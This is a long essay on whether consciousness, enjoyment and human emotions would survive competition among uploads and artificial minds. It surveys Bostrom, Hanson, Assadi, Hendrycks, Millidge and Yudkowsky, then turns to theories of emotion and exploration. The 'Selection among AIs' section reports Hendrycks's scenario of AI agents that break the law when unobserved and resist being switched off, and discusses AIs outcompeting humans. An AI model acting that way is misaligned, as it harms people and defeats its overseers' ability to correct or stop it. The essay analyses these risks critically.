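Many people expect competition to keep making things better because it seems to have done so until now. Evolution started with unconscious life and led to animals with minds, language and reason. In the last few centuries, technology and trade have given billions of people longer and freer lives. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) calls this the Panglossian view, after the optimist Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, and raises two objections to it.

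One objection is that the record may owe a great deal to luck. Perhaps life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose. Anyone able to wonder about this would live on one of the other planets and look back on an unbroken run of success. We would see the same run whether progress was likely or very unlikely, so we can't use it to tell which. The other objection is that even a dependable trend can end. Bostrom describes how evolution could go on producing more complex and intelligent beings while everything we care about disappeared. He doesn't predict this, but he thinks we don't know enough to rule it out.

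Competition may already have changed human life in a way that few people would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the researcher Guive Assadi gives the example of farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers ate worse and suffered more disease than hunter-gatherers did. Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could still be good, but not because anyone made it so.

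### Outsourced minds and endless work

Bostrom's first scenario begins with uploads who make many copies of themselves. Engineers gradually learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so they bring in more money. An upload who has to do her accounts can now rent an arithmetic module, and maintaining her own becomes wasteful. Later she rents a language module to put her thoughts into words. Finally, she lets an executive module scan her goals and manage her life. Some uploads still choose to do all this themselves, but they are less efficient, and others outcompete them over time.

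This process could end with no conscious beings left. The economy could consist of modules and networks of modules that are far more intelligent than anything alive today but feel nothing. Bostrom compares them to corporations and states, which most people value only for what they do for human beings. He doesn't object to minds made of silicon, but he thinks this world would be worthless because its immense wealth would benefit no one. The scenario assumes that powerful minds could lack consciousness, which is a separate question.

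It also assumes that the most efficient bundle of abilities would not look much like a human mind. The bundle might look like one if a mathematics module works well only with a language module built to fit it, and both need a matching executive module. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no strong reason to expect it, since human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons.

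In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious but have nothing to enjoy. People value humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation, friendship and parenting for their own sake, and the inclinations behind these activities once helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But in future, the fittest way to live might be ceaseless, repetitive work aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom uses the term *eudaemonic agents* for beings that are conscious and do some things simply for enjoyment. They would lose out in both scenarios because of these traits.

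Competition might not favour misery, however. Assadi suggests that digital workers could become better at their jobs through greater concentration, more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly. A world of workers who enjoyed their work would be far less bleak than a world of terrified ones, although there might be no music in either.

### Why leisure may be temporary

People in rich countries today have leisure and small families because, according to Bostrom, human nature is in *evolutionary disequilibrium*, meaning that our inherited desires no longer maximise the number of our descendants. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Hardly anyone does, because evolution gave us desires for sex and for looking after children rather than a strong desire for descendants as such. Bostrom thinks that if technology and society stayed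 as they are, people would probably come to want large families for their own sake or to dislike birth control. Cultural change could bring this about sooner than genetic change. He cites the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes contraception, whose women had nine children on average.

Slow reproduction also protects our standard of living. A human child takes many years to grow up, but an upload could make an adult copy of itself almost instantly. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, and no economy could keep up with unrestricted copying.

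If, for example, an upload cost £10 a day to run and another copy could earn £50, copying would be profitable and people would make more copies. The new copies would compete with the old ones for work until wages fell close to £10, leaving almost nothing to spend on concerts. Bostrom adds that a welfare scheme that guaranteed every upload an income while allowing unlimited copying would quickly go bankrupt. Settling space would not help for long, because even expansion at the speed of light would add resources much more slowly than a population can double.

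The economist Robin Hanson has studied such an economy since the 1990s, most fully in his book *The Age of Em* (an "em" is an upload). Assadi explains some of Hanson's ideas in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*. Hanson calls the present a *dreamtime*, a period in which wealth grows faster than population and people can keep beliefs and habits that don't help them survive. A subsistence fisherman who is wrong about where the fish are will go hungry, but Assadi's opinion about a rebellion in Russia has very little effect on his fitness.

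The dreamtime will end if economic growth slows and population growth does not. Assadi finds it plausible that economic growth must slow, because the laws of nature probably limit how well most tasks can be done, and improvements become smaller as technology approaches that limit. Continued population growth is less certain. He says researchers have challenged the popular argument that groups with large families must eventually take over. But their challenge is about people who have children, whereas a few uploads who wanted to copy themselves without limit could fill the available computers even if everyone else disapproved.

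Ems might come to approve of their world, much as the listener in our earlier example came to adore the jingles. The podcast's host recalls Hanson's idea that ems could change their preferences to suit their circumstances and love work more. Assadi asks what people would have chosen *beforehand*, because the members of almost any society will probably think its arrangements reasonable.

Hanson has more recently warned about the opposite danger, too little selection. In The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he argues that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that made earlier civilisations robust, and that unless it changes course radically, a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present order. Part of his concern is *cultural drift*. When a society can survive almost any custom, its customs can change for a long time while harmful ones go uncorrected. If Hanson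 is right, the freedom that lets people pursue love and art for their own sake could also let them lose the habits it depends on.

### Would showing off preserve art and play?

Beings can be poor and still play. Bostrom points out that our Pleistocene ancestors also did many things with no narrow practical use. One explanation is that such behaviour is a *costly signal*. Only a fit peacock can sustain an extravagant tail, so the tail is reliable evidence of fitness, and peahens find it attractive. Similarly, a witty speech may show a quick mind, and a lavish feast may show that the host is rich. If future minds also had to prove qualities that others couldn't see, art, play and perhaps even consciousness might survive as evidence of those qualities.

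Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt this hope. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, better evidence than display might be available. Professional lenders already prefer bank statements to Rolex watches, and future auditors might be able to inspect a mind directly. Third, some displays are not worth preserving. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, competing chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth, and future displays might resemble this more than poetry.

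The reply about mates is the weakest of these, because people and nations also compete for prestige. Bostrom quotes a passage that gives the Moon landings as an example. The possibility of auditing is more troubling. If an auditor could certify that an upload could write a great symphony, the upload would no longer need to write it to impress anyone. She would write it only if she wanted the symphony itself, and competition might remove wishes of that kind. Displays that take great effort would still be useful among minds that could not trust one another's auditors.

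### Growing rich and losing anyway

When one species outcompetes another, the loser usually runs out of resources and dies out. Bostrom distinguishes this from a case where eudaemonic agents survive, perhaps in the same numbers as before, but control a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One spends part of its income on festivals, and its wealth grows by 2% a year. The other reinvests the same share of its income, and its wealth grows by 3%.

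| Years | Wealth of the slower group (start = 1) | Wealth of the faster group (start = 1) | Slower group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 7 | 19 | 27% |
| 250 | 141 | 1,619 | 8% |
| 500 | about 20,000 | about 2.6 million | 0.8% |

After 500 years the festival-goers are about 20,000 times richer than when they started, but they hold less than 1% of total wealth. If their population has not grown, each of them lives in extraordinary luxury. Someone who only wanted her descendants to have good lives would be delighted, but Bostrom would still call the outcome a disaster, because the other group has used nearly all the space, sunlight and matter that could have supported more lives worth living. He also doubts that the festival-goers could keep what they have, since their rivals are now about 130 times richer and might take the rest.

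How quickly the slower group's share of wealth shrinks depends on the difference in growth. If the festivals reduced growth only from 3% to 2.99%, the slower group would still hold about 49% of the wealth after 500 years, and its share would take almost 50,000 years to fall below 1%. No economy could grow by 3% a year for that long, because it would run out of atoms. A pleasure that slowed growth this little might therefore survive until growth stopped, as long as the faster group did not seize what the slower one owned.

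### Taxes, treaties and a singleton

Bostrom considers two ways to prevent his scenarios. The first is to stop non-eudaemonic minds from arising. Exact copying would prevent random mutations, but new kinds of mind could still come from recombined modules, enhancement, learning or new ideas, and a society that banned all of these would stagnate. Some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

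The second way, which he prefers, is to change which types succeed. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that kept their own faculties, so that they remained the fittest type in at least part of the economy. It wouldn't have to eliminate the other types. Unconscious robots could make everyone richer, much as other species are useful to us today.

Bostrom argues that letting people spend their own money on whatever they love might not preserve human values. More productive agents could rob the eudaemonic ones by force or through unfair laws. The eudaemonic agents' preferences could also change over many generations. Finally, a million people might all want joyful beings to exist in the distant future, yet each might spend her money on something else because her own contribution would make almost no difference.

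However, a country that taxed efficiency would fall behind countries that did not, so selection would begin again among countries. Governments that foresaw this might abandon the tax before their rivals overtook them. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code with its own means of enforcement. A singleton could leave most people's lives alone, but it would have to prevent any serious challenge from inside.

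A war could also end in a singleton. Bostrom imagines minds that can permanently commit to an alliance and let others verify the commitment. Eudaemonic agents who joined the winning side could then be safe forever, though the war would destroy a great deal. Any singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent, so Bostrom treats whether anyone should promote one now as a separate question.

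Assadi is less insistent on a single power. He thinks a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent an evolutionary future. In the last case, an unconquerable community could ignore how efficient its neighbours had become.

Coordination without a ruler has worked on a small scale. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Assadi describes a fishing village in Turkey that the economist Elinor Ostrom studied. The villagers listed everyone allowed to fish, divided the water into numbered zones, and had each person move to the next zone every day. Anyone who fished in the wrong zone got in the way of the person whose turn it was, so cheating was easy to notice. An upload that secretly copied itself on private computers would be much harder to notice.

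Assadi thinks an evolutionary future is unavoidable if all three safeguards are missing, so the chance of such a future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose there is a 70% chance of no world government, a 70% chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 70% chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are missing. The chance of an evolutionary future would then be at least 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Assadi does not advocate any particular estimate, but he argues that anyone who dismisses the danger would have to be very confident that at least one safeguard will exist.

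### Selection among AIs

The most successful competitors may be artificial minds, which would not have human values by default. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will apply to AI systems because they will meet its three conditions: they will differ from one another, later versions will resemble earlier ones, and some versions will spread faster than others. Companies and armies will at first select AIs by deciding which ones to use and imitate. Eventually, generations of AIs could follow one another within minutes.

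Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and can also profit from breaking the law, so it tends to do better, and other companies copy it. An agent that its owner cannot easily switch off also lasts longer than one that is easy to replace. Hendrycks calls such traits *selfish* if they help an AI spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends to be selfish.

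This claim is narrower than the view that selection destroys every value except fitness. Hendrycks is mainly concerned with how AIs would treat humans, and he thinks they might cooperate with one another. He argues that several mechanisms that support cooperation in nature would not protect us. Reciprocity requires a partner who can return the favour, and once AIs are far more capable than people, we may have as little to offer them as ravens have to offer us. Natural selection can favour kindness to relatives, but we are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Groups of cooperators can defeat less cooperative groups, but a group of AIs would gain nothing by including humans who contributed nothing.

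The argument is weaker while humans still choose which AIs to copy. Friendliness to people can then help an AI spread, just as tameness helped dogs. This protection would be much less reliable if AIs designed their own successors, or if people could not tell useful systems from those that only appeared useful. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies towards giving AIs that much control.

### Could kind agents copy ruthless ones?

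Even if humans became useless as workers, human values could still determine what work is done. A mother who hires a guard out of love for her children doesn't need to be good at fighting. In the same way, people might own highly competitive AIs that earned money and provided security on their behalf.

Such an arrangement could last if kind agents can do whatever ruthless agents do. A being that wants to create happy lives and one that wants to make paperclips both need energy, factories and protection from attack. The first can copy every move the second makes until the end, when it uses its resources for happy lives instead. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called the general version of this idea the *strategy-stealing assumption*, adapting a term from game theory. It holds, roughly, that good values are no disadvantage in competition because agents who have them can use any strategy that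 works for others.

In our earlier example, the slower group could have copied its rival's strategy by saving just as much for 500 years and holding its festivals afterwards. It would then have kept half of the world's wealth, but it would have gone without festivals for those 500 years, and its members might have come to love saving for its own sake.

Competition can also hurt everyone involved. For example, two countries in an arms race may both wish they could spend less on weapons. Both would gain from an agreement they could trust, though this problem is hard to solve in practice. Better ways of checking whether others keep their promises would help.

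Agents who would not want an agreement are harder to deal with. Some writers call hypothetical beings "locusts" if they want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A paperclip maker would rather save the galaxy for paperclips, so it could agree with others to expand more slowly, but a locust would lose what it wanted most by slowing down. Beings with other values could not copy the locusts without destroying the resources they hoped to use.

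Strategy stealing can fail in more ordinary ways too. An agent that refuses to lie or torture has fewer options than one that will do anything. People who want to protect fragile human bodies have a weakness their enemies can attack. A group that stops to think about its values may fall behind one that doesn't, and a group that doesn't care what its descendants value doesn't have to spend effort guarding against value drift. Some ruthless agents would have handicaps too, so these disadvantages don't mean that the worst values always win.

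Locusts remain the hardest case because neither bargaining nor imitation works against them. One alternative is to prevent anyone from creating them, or to stop them before they become powerful. That could require control over copying, weapons and space travel, which would bring back the dangers of a singleton.

A world of locusts might still contain some things that humans value. Locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships and defeat rivals, so they would probably go on learning. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, they would be conscious too. There is less reason to expect kindness towards those who have nothing to offer, because such kindness would not help a locust expand.

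### Can competition create human values?

Beren Millidge gave a more hopeful account in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He observed that human values came out of fierce competition, so competition cannot always destroy them. In his view they are not arbitrary, because affection and friendship help us find allies, play and curiosity help us explore, anger makes us punish cheats, and envy helps stop one person from gaining too much power. Many other animals have similar drives. Human societies built on these drives to develop ideas such as honour, justice and charity, which each generation could teach to the next.

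Millidge also doubts that one perfect competitor would replace all the others. Many species of plankton coexist, even though they compete intensely in fairly uniform water. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage (*frequency-dependent selection*). This gives a reason to expect variety among future minds, but it doesn't show that any of them would enjoy life, since plankton are varied and presumably feel no enjoyment.

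His case for recognisable values rests mainly on cooperation. A standard game shows why even selfish agents may cooperate. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting always scores higher. Suppose, though, that after every round there is a probability δ (delta) of another, and that your partner cooperates until you defect, then always defects. Your expected total is $3/(1-\delta)$ if you always cooperate and $5+\delta/(1-\delta)$ if you always defect, so cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more.

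Millidge lists six conditions under which competition might produce values like ours, and he raises doubts about several of them himself:

| Condition | Why it matters | Would future minds meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain a bully | Not if one mind became stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from cooperation | Both sides benefit from trade | Less so if each mind cared about only one thing |
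| Ways to prevent cheating | Many human values exist to discourage it | Perhaps too well, since mind-reading might make such values unnecessary |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats suffer for it later | Probably, since digital memories could be excellent |
| Good communication | Agents can make and maintain agreements | Probably better than humans do |
| Limited computing power | Simple rules are cheaper than calculating every case | Not if minds could work out exactly when cheating would pay |

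Power may be the most important of these conditions. A strong player that could seize its partner's resources and earn 4 points a round alone would have no reason to accept 3 points for cooperating. Millidge replies that a mind can be stronger than any other single mind without being stronger than all of them together. Coalitions could restrain such a mind, though they would protect humans only if some members wanted to include us.

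Acting like a friend is also different from being one. The players in our game have no affection for each other. One reader replied to the published transcript that habits learned for their usefulness can disappear as soon as they stop being useful, whereas humans want friendship for its own sake. A highly intelligent AI might work out when to cooperate without ever liking anybody. Another reply compared a society of such AIs to a world of only corporations, which can keep agreements and protect their reputations but do not matter for their own sake.

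Millidge's argument could survive this criticism if agents cooperated better by caring about their partners than by calculating their own advantage. A mind that truly cared about its allies would not look for a chance to betray them, so others could trust it more. Agents that valued keeping promises for its own sake would also gain trust. But selection would then favour loyalty to useful partners, which is only part of human morality. It also would not have to produce the same feelings as ours, since evolution might have found several ways to make animals sociable.

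Digital minds might also merge instead of cooperating as separate individuals. Millidge suggests that a growing "super-mind" would have to offer values that new members could accept, which might favour something like liberalism. But the terms of a merger would also depend on bargaining power. If a mind that cared only about paperclips had 99% of the power, it could merge with a music lover and give her love of music a weight of 1% in their shared values. She might accept this if she expected to achieve less alone. Her love of music would survive, but it would have little influence on what the larger mind did.

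### What would decide the question

Whether enjoyment and consciousness would survive competition depends largely on the resources they use. If they come with any mind capable of planning and learning, competition cannot remove them without making the mind less capable. If they are separate processes that use energy, competitors have a reason to remove them. Even then, there would be far more time to respond if they slowed growth by 0.01 percentage points than if they slowed it by one point. Time spent on pleasure could matter more than the energy needed to feel it. A worker who stops to listen to music produces less, while enjoying the work itself doesn't reduce output.

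The outcome also depends on how easy it is to defend what one owns. In space, long distances might let a settled group hold off attackers with far more resources while using few of its own. But the most efficient large structures might be easy targets. Strong defences would let the festival-goers keep their 0.8% and avoid extinction, but would not stop faster expanders from reaching most of the unclaimed resources first.

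Assadi suggests that rapid technological change now limits selection, because a practice that wins under one technology may be useless under the next. If progress eventually slows, selection will have more time to favour whatever works best. Among digital minds, this might happen even before progress slows, since they could pass through many generations before the technology changed.

Finally, coordination would have to begin early enough. Minds that could inspect one another might make agreements that no human government could enforce today, and use them to protect music, leisure and love. But a treaty would not bind colonizers who had already left for other stars, and ships sent to enforce it might never catch up.

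## Which human emotions would a far more capable mind still have?

Fear keeps people out of burning buildings, while grief for a dead friend doesn't obviously help anyone. If competition and self-redesign remove useless traits, fear seems more likely to survive than grief. But a mind with different needs might have no use for fear either, or might avoid danger without feeling afraid. So we need to ask what each emotion does for us, whether a far more capable mind would need the same thing, and whether that requires anything like the human feeling.

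### Emotion as an interruption

Herbert Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, started with a mind that has many needs but can attend to only a few things at once. In safe surroundings, it could finish one goal before starting the next. But someone doing a sum when a car swerves towards her has to react before she finishes. She needs a second process that detects urgent needs and can interrupt the current goal. Simon thought that much of what we call emotion is this interruption.

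He lists three sources of interruption: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as thirst, and alarming associations in memory. Interruptions usually help. For example, a trained soldier who hears aircraft approaching drops what he is doing and begins a long, organised series of actions. Interruptions do harm when the alarm is so persistent that it also keeps interrupting the response to it.

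Simon also explains why emotion fades with practice. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, whereas a skilled one can talk while balancing. An experienced salesman finds customers less stressful because he can predict them. This suggests that a far more capable mind would be calmer than we are in any situation it understood. But Simon considers other people the most active and unpredictable part of our surroundings, so posthumans might not be calm when dealing with one another.

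In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) trace emotions to interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions. For example, the violation of one motive can disturb the processes that serve others. If they are right, a robot with many competing motives would develop some emotions without engineers having to add them separately. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) place their own theory in the same family, which they call conflict theories.

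This argument depends on attention being scarce. A posthuman with much more of it might deal with the swerving car without stopping the sum. Simon's partial answer is that parts of a mind that depend on one another need a coordinator, which has to handle things one after another. He also admits that his theory probably doesn't cover the intense emotion people feel when listening to music.

### Does emotion need a living body?

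An interruption need not feel like anything, as when a phone's alarm cuts off its music. Some theorists therefore look for emotion in the body. William James argued in 1884 that we feel afraid because we notice ourselves trembling, reversing the common-sense order. Later versions of this idea treat feelings as the brain's ongoing estimate of how well it is keeping a living body within safe limits.

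Simon takes a middle position. He assumes that the feeling comes from bodily arousal, but that the arousal comes after the brain has switched goals. He cites evidence that animals still show normal emotional behaviour after extensive damage to the connections between the brain and the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, gut and glands. This counts against the view that arousal causes the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the animals still felt anything.

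The two kinds of account lead to different expectations:

| | If emotion is a way of managing goals | If emotion is part of regulating a living body |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced human | Keeps most emotions, but has fewer interruptions as she learns to predict more | Keeps them while her body stays much the same, so a new heart or new hormones could alter them |
| Upload | Keeps them if the copy preserves how her goals interact | Loses or distorts them unless she has a good simulated body |
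| Artificial mind | Has something similar if it has many goals, limited attention and urgent dangers | Has none in the full sense unless it must keep itself alive in some comparable way |

Both accounts could be partly true. An upload with a crude simulated body might still drop everything when her brother is ill, but report that she no longer feels anything as she does so. Her love would still guide her actions, even though she no longer felt it. Engineers might be able to prevent this by simulating her heart and gut in detail, though people disagree about whether a simulated body would be enough. That detail would also be an obvious cut to save money.

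### The emotions mammals share

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide human values into three layers: mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of culture. For the first layer, they draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who identify seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking (exploring and wanting), rage, fear, lust, care for the young, panic or grief at separation, and play. The circuits for these emotions lie mostly beneath the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that is so large in humans. Fear, for example, involves parts of the amygdala and hypothalamus, while care depends partly on the hormone oxytocin.

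Sarma and Hay suggest that engineers could join these old systems to an artificial intellect instead of a neocortex. They think an AI that began with mammalian values might need fewer examples to learn other human values, which it could pick up from literature, film and human behaviour. They don't expect an AI to have such values by default, and give the example of a household robot that correctly works out that the family cat is nutritious but doesn't recognise what the cat means to the family.

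The division into layers is probably too neat, because culture also affects what triggers each system. An insult to the family name enrages one man and makes another laugh. A mind with all seven systems but no human history might love, rage and grieve as we do, but over things we would find baffling.

### Fear, love, grief and sympathy

Any mind with something to lose needs to notice threats in time, so some counterpart of fear should be very common. It need not resemble human fear. According to Sarma and Hay, the early stage of fear in mammals is typically immobility, which may hide an animal from a predator but would not help a mind on a server. Human fear would also be too strong for some posthumans. An upload who made a backup last night would lose only a day of her life if her computer burned down, but she might still be terrified, because she inherited her fear of death from a body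 that had no backup.

*Romantic love* seems to combine lust and care with an attachment to one particular person. A common explanation is that this attachment makes people reliable. Someone who would leave as soon as they met a slightly better partner would be risky to raise a child with, and love stops people from making such comparisons. Minds that reproduce by copying don't need help with mating, and minds that can inspect one another could verify each other's promises. They might form lasting partnerships without desire, jealousy or delight in a particular face.

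*Grief* is harder to explain by its usefulness. In *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996) ask what kind of mechanism could produce it. A central idea is what they call perturbance, a partial or total loss of control over one's attention. Dan Lloyd gives a mild example in his *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*. While thinking about their paper, he watched his one-year-old daughter open and close a cabinet door, felt a pang of love, and could no longer think about the paper.

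In *What is Grief and What Causes It to Endure?*, Beaudoin describes grief as the perturbance, or repetitive thought, that occurs while a mind dismantles its attachment to someone. A widow's habits and plans nearly all involve her husband, so for months she keeps setting two places at the table. A mind that could find and revise every such habit in a second might never grieve in this way. *Mental Perturbance*, by Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, connects such repetitive thoughts with insomnia and addiction as well as emotion, so a designer of minds would have good reason to want attachment without these thoughts.

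It isn't clear that anyone could build a mind that becomes attached to others but recovers from their deaths in a second. In young mammals, separation from a caregiver sets off the panic and grief system, and the distress drives them back towards others. This is useful as long as the caregiver can return. After a death the distress can't bring anyone back, so adult grief may be largely a side effect of a bond that works well in other circumstances. But if being attached to someone partly means that nobody else can replace them, a mind that recovered so quickly may not have been attached.

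Sympathy helps us understand what others feel and makes us want to help them. People seem to understand others partly by imagining themselves in their place, which works because human minds are so alike. An artificial mind built differently could not rely on this. It would have to predict us from the outside, as an engineer predicts how a bridge will bend. It might do this more accurately than our closest friends can without caring whether we were in pain.

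The wish to help plausibly began as care for the young, which humans have extended to friends, strangers and other animals. A mind that never had young would lack this starting point. It might still learn to treat useful partners well, for the reasons Millidge gives, but humans also sympathize with those who have nothing to offer.

### The dispute about boredom

Boredom is a good test case because it seems useful to almost any mind. All capable minds have to learn, and learning means trying new things. So we might expect boredom to be the human emotion most likely to reappear in minds unrelated to ours.

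Yudkowsky disagrees. His *In Praise of Boredom* lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities that matter most for the future. He argues that people want a particular kind of novelty. Roughly speaking, an activity stays fresh while it teaches us something we didn't know. Playing one level of Super Mario forever would be dreadful, and slightly changing the colour of the pixels would not help. But nobody tires of breathing, because it supports everything else we do, or of thinking, because it takes so many forms.

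Yudkowsky thinks that evolution gave us boredom to make us explore, and that we now want novelty for its own sake. In *Value is Fragile*, he predicts that the vast majority of minds that maximise some goal would explore only as much as is efficient. A mind that wanted only paperclips, for example, would at first put a great deal of effort into finding better ways to make them. As its discoveries became less valuable, it would search less and keep using the best method it had found.

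Critics reply that nobody needs to build boredom into an artificial mind, because the mind will acquire it as a means to whatever it wants. Systems that pursue goals often fail because they get stuck repeating themselves, so any mind that had to do science or build spaceships would learn to move on. In their example, a gold-mining machine would get bored of research that never produced more gold, though not of digging.

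### How much novelty is worth having?

Suppose a mind plays one game every evening and has $n$ evenings left. It knows a game that always gives it 0.8 units of enjoyment. It also has an endless supply of untried games, each equally likely to give anything from 0 to 1 units, and it learns a game's exact value by playing it for one evening. The mind wants as much total enjoyment as possible and doesn't care about novelty for its own sake.

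Let $b$ be the value of the best game it has found. An untried game is worth 1/2 on average, so trying one costs $b-\tfrac12$ that evening. The new game will be better than the old one with probability $1-b$, and if it is, it will be better by $(1-b)/2$ on average. The mind can enjoy that improvement on each of the $n-1$ evenings that remain. It should therefore try a new game only if

$$(n-1)\,\frac{(1-b)^2}{2} > b-\frac12, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad b<\frac{\sqrt n}{\sqrt n+1}.$$

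| Evenings left | How good a game must be, at first, to end the search | New games it tries, on average | Share of all evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76, so the known game will do | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.91 | about 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.990 | about 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | about 1,000 | 0.1% |

A mind that lives longer tries more new things but spends a smaller share of its life on them, all at the beginning. A mind with a million evenings would try new games for about three years and then play a single game for more than 2,700 years. If it already knew a game worth 1 at the start, it would never try another.

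Mathematicians call choices like this *bandit problems*, after slot machines, and study much messier versions. *Infinite Arms Bandit* (2018) also has a player who tries a new machine only while the best one so far falls short of a standard that depends on the number of plays. In most of these problems a machine's payoff varies from one play to the next, so the player needs many trials, which makes exploration slightly more worthwhile. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013) cites a classic result that the loss of a player with no prior knowledge must grow with the logarithm of the number of plays. Going from a thousand plays to a million therefore only about doubles the loss. If the player knows how good the best machine is, and that every other machine is worse by at least some known amount, the total loss can stay below a fixed limit however many plays there are.

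Some curiosity is useful, which is a reason to expect it in a far more capable mind. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) examines a choice between a familiar option and an uncertain one. Under its benchmark policy, the player always tries the uncertain option if its expected shortfall is less than 0.276 times the uncertainty about it. For example, if the option looks 0.2 points worse, the player will try it when the uncertainty is one point but may not when the uncertainty falls to half a point.

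*On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016) describes a theorem by Donald Berry and Bert Fristedt that contrasts sharply with human boredom. In problems where each try either succeeds or fails, if the best choice succeeds, it is still the best choice for the next try. People, however, often switch after a success. A woman who has played a wonderful record four times in a row will usually put on something else, even though she still likes it.

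These results assume that the options don't change. If rivals kept inventing better strategies, or old methods stopped working, exploration would stay useful, so the critics have a strong point here. A mind that could not calculate the value of exploring might also rely on restlessness as a cruder guide. Simon lists impatience and discouragement among the ways a mind can end a search that is getting nowhere, and something like them would probably reappear in very different minds. But human boredom also makes us abandon things that are going well, and the argument from usefulness gives much less reason to expect that in other minds.

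Yudkowsky may overstate how much novelty humans want. One reader of his essay replied that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way for years, and that they want a new car or a promotion for the status rather than to learn anything. Another pointed out that some people play Mario Kart thousands of times and still enjoy it. A third suggested that interest recovers with time, so eating strawberries every six months might never become dull. If so, a posthuman could repeat a large but fixed set of pleasures for ever, and many of us would consider that a good life.

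### Which values would reappear?

An informal classification from the online debate about these essays sorts evolved values by the conditions that produce them:

| What the mind is like | Values it is likely to have |
|---|---|
| It pursues goals of any kind | Power, resources |
| It has roughly human intelligence | Knowledge, boredom |
| It evolved under competition | Survival, reproduction, loyalty to family |
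| It also cannot copy itself | Individual identity, fear of death |
| It also cannot reward itself directly | Pleasure, pain |
| It reproduces sexually | Sex, status, beauty |
| It is intelligent and reproduces sexually | Music, art, humour |
| It is intelligent but cannot prove its beliefs to others | Honesty, reputation, piety |
| It has a particular environment and history | Salt, sugar, Mozart |

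These are conjectures, since we can study minds from only one planet, and Yudkowsky disputes boredom's place in the second row. But the table is useful because it shows which conditions posthumans might stop meeting. Uploads could copy themselves, reward themselves directly and perhaps let others inspect their beliefs, so three of the rows would no longer describe them.

Uploads might still keep those values, since they would start with them. But an artificial mind that began under the same conditions might never acquire a fear of death.

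### Emotions humans cannot feel

Bostrom argues that posthumans might have valuable emotions that our brains can't produce. He compares us to a child who hears adults talk about romantic love and can't see why they make such a fuss about it. Explaining it to her more carefully would not help much, because she lacks the capacity to feel it.

He supports this with a second analogy. A tribe has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. One day a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and a sea. Even before anyone explores that land, the tribe could reasonably expect it to hold something valuable. Likewise, the mental states open to posthumans vastly outnumber those open to us, and it would be odd if ours already included all the best ones.

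The argument gives some reason to think that such emotions are possible, but little to think that posthumans would find them. A larger range of mental states presumably contains more dreadful ones too. The child is also an unusually favourable case. Her body will develop the capacity for romantic love without anyone designing it, and many people who have already made the same change can tell her it was worth it, whereas the first person to acquire a new emotion would have nobody to tell them that.

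The child also keeps most of her earlier emotions. When she falls in love at nineteen, she still loves her parents, fears falling, and laughs at some of the same jokes. A posthuman who added new emotions to the old ones in this way would have extended human emotional life. That would be harder to say of a posthuman who had to remove the circuits for the old emotions to make room for new ones.

### Replacing pain with degrees of pleasure

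In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) proposes using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life and replace it with inherited "gradients of bliss". Bad news would then make a posthuman less happy, but never unhappy. Bostrom also considers this possible, and suggests that an experience that would overwhelm a human might seem merely "spicy" to a differently built mind.

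Pearce argues that we could do without pain because differences in pleasure could carry the same information about what to avoid. Suppose that on a scale from −10 to 10 a burn feels like −8 and a warm bath like 4. If we halve every number and add 5, the burn becomes 1 and the bath becomes 7. Nothing on the new scale is below zero, but someone who always picks the option with the highest expected value will make the same choices as before, even between gambles.

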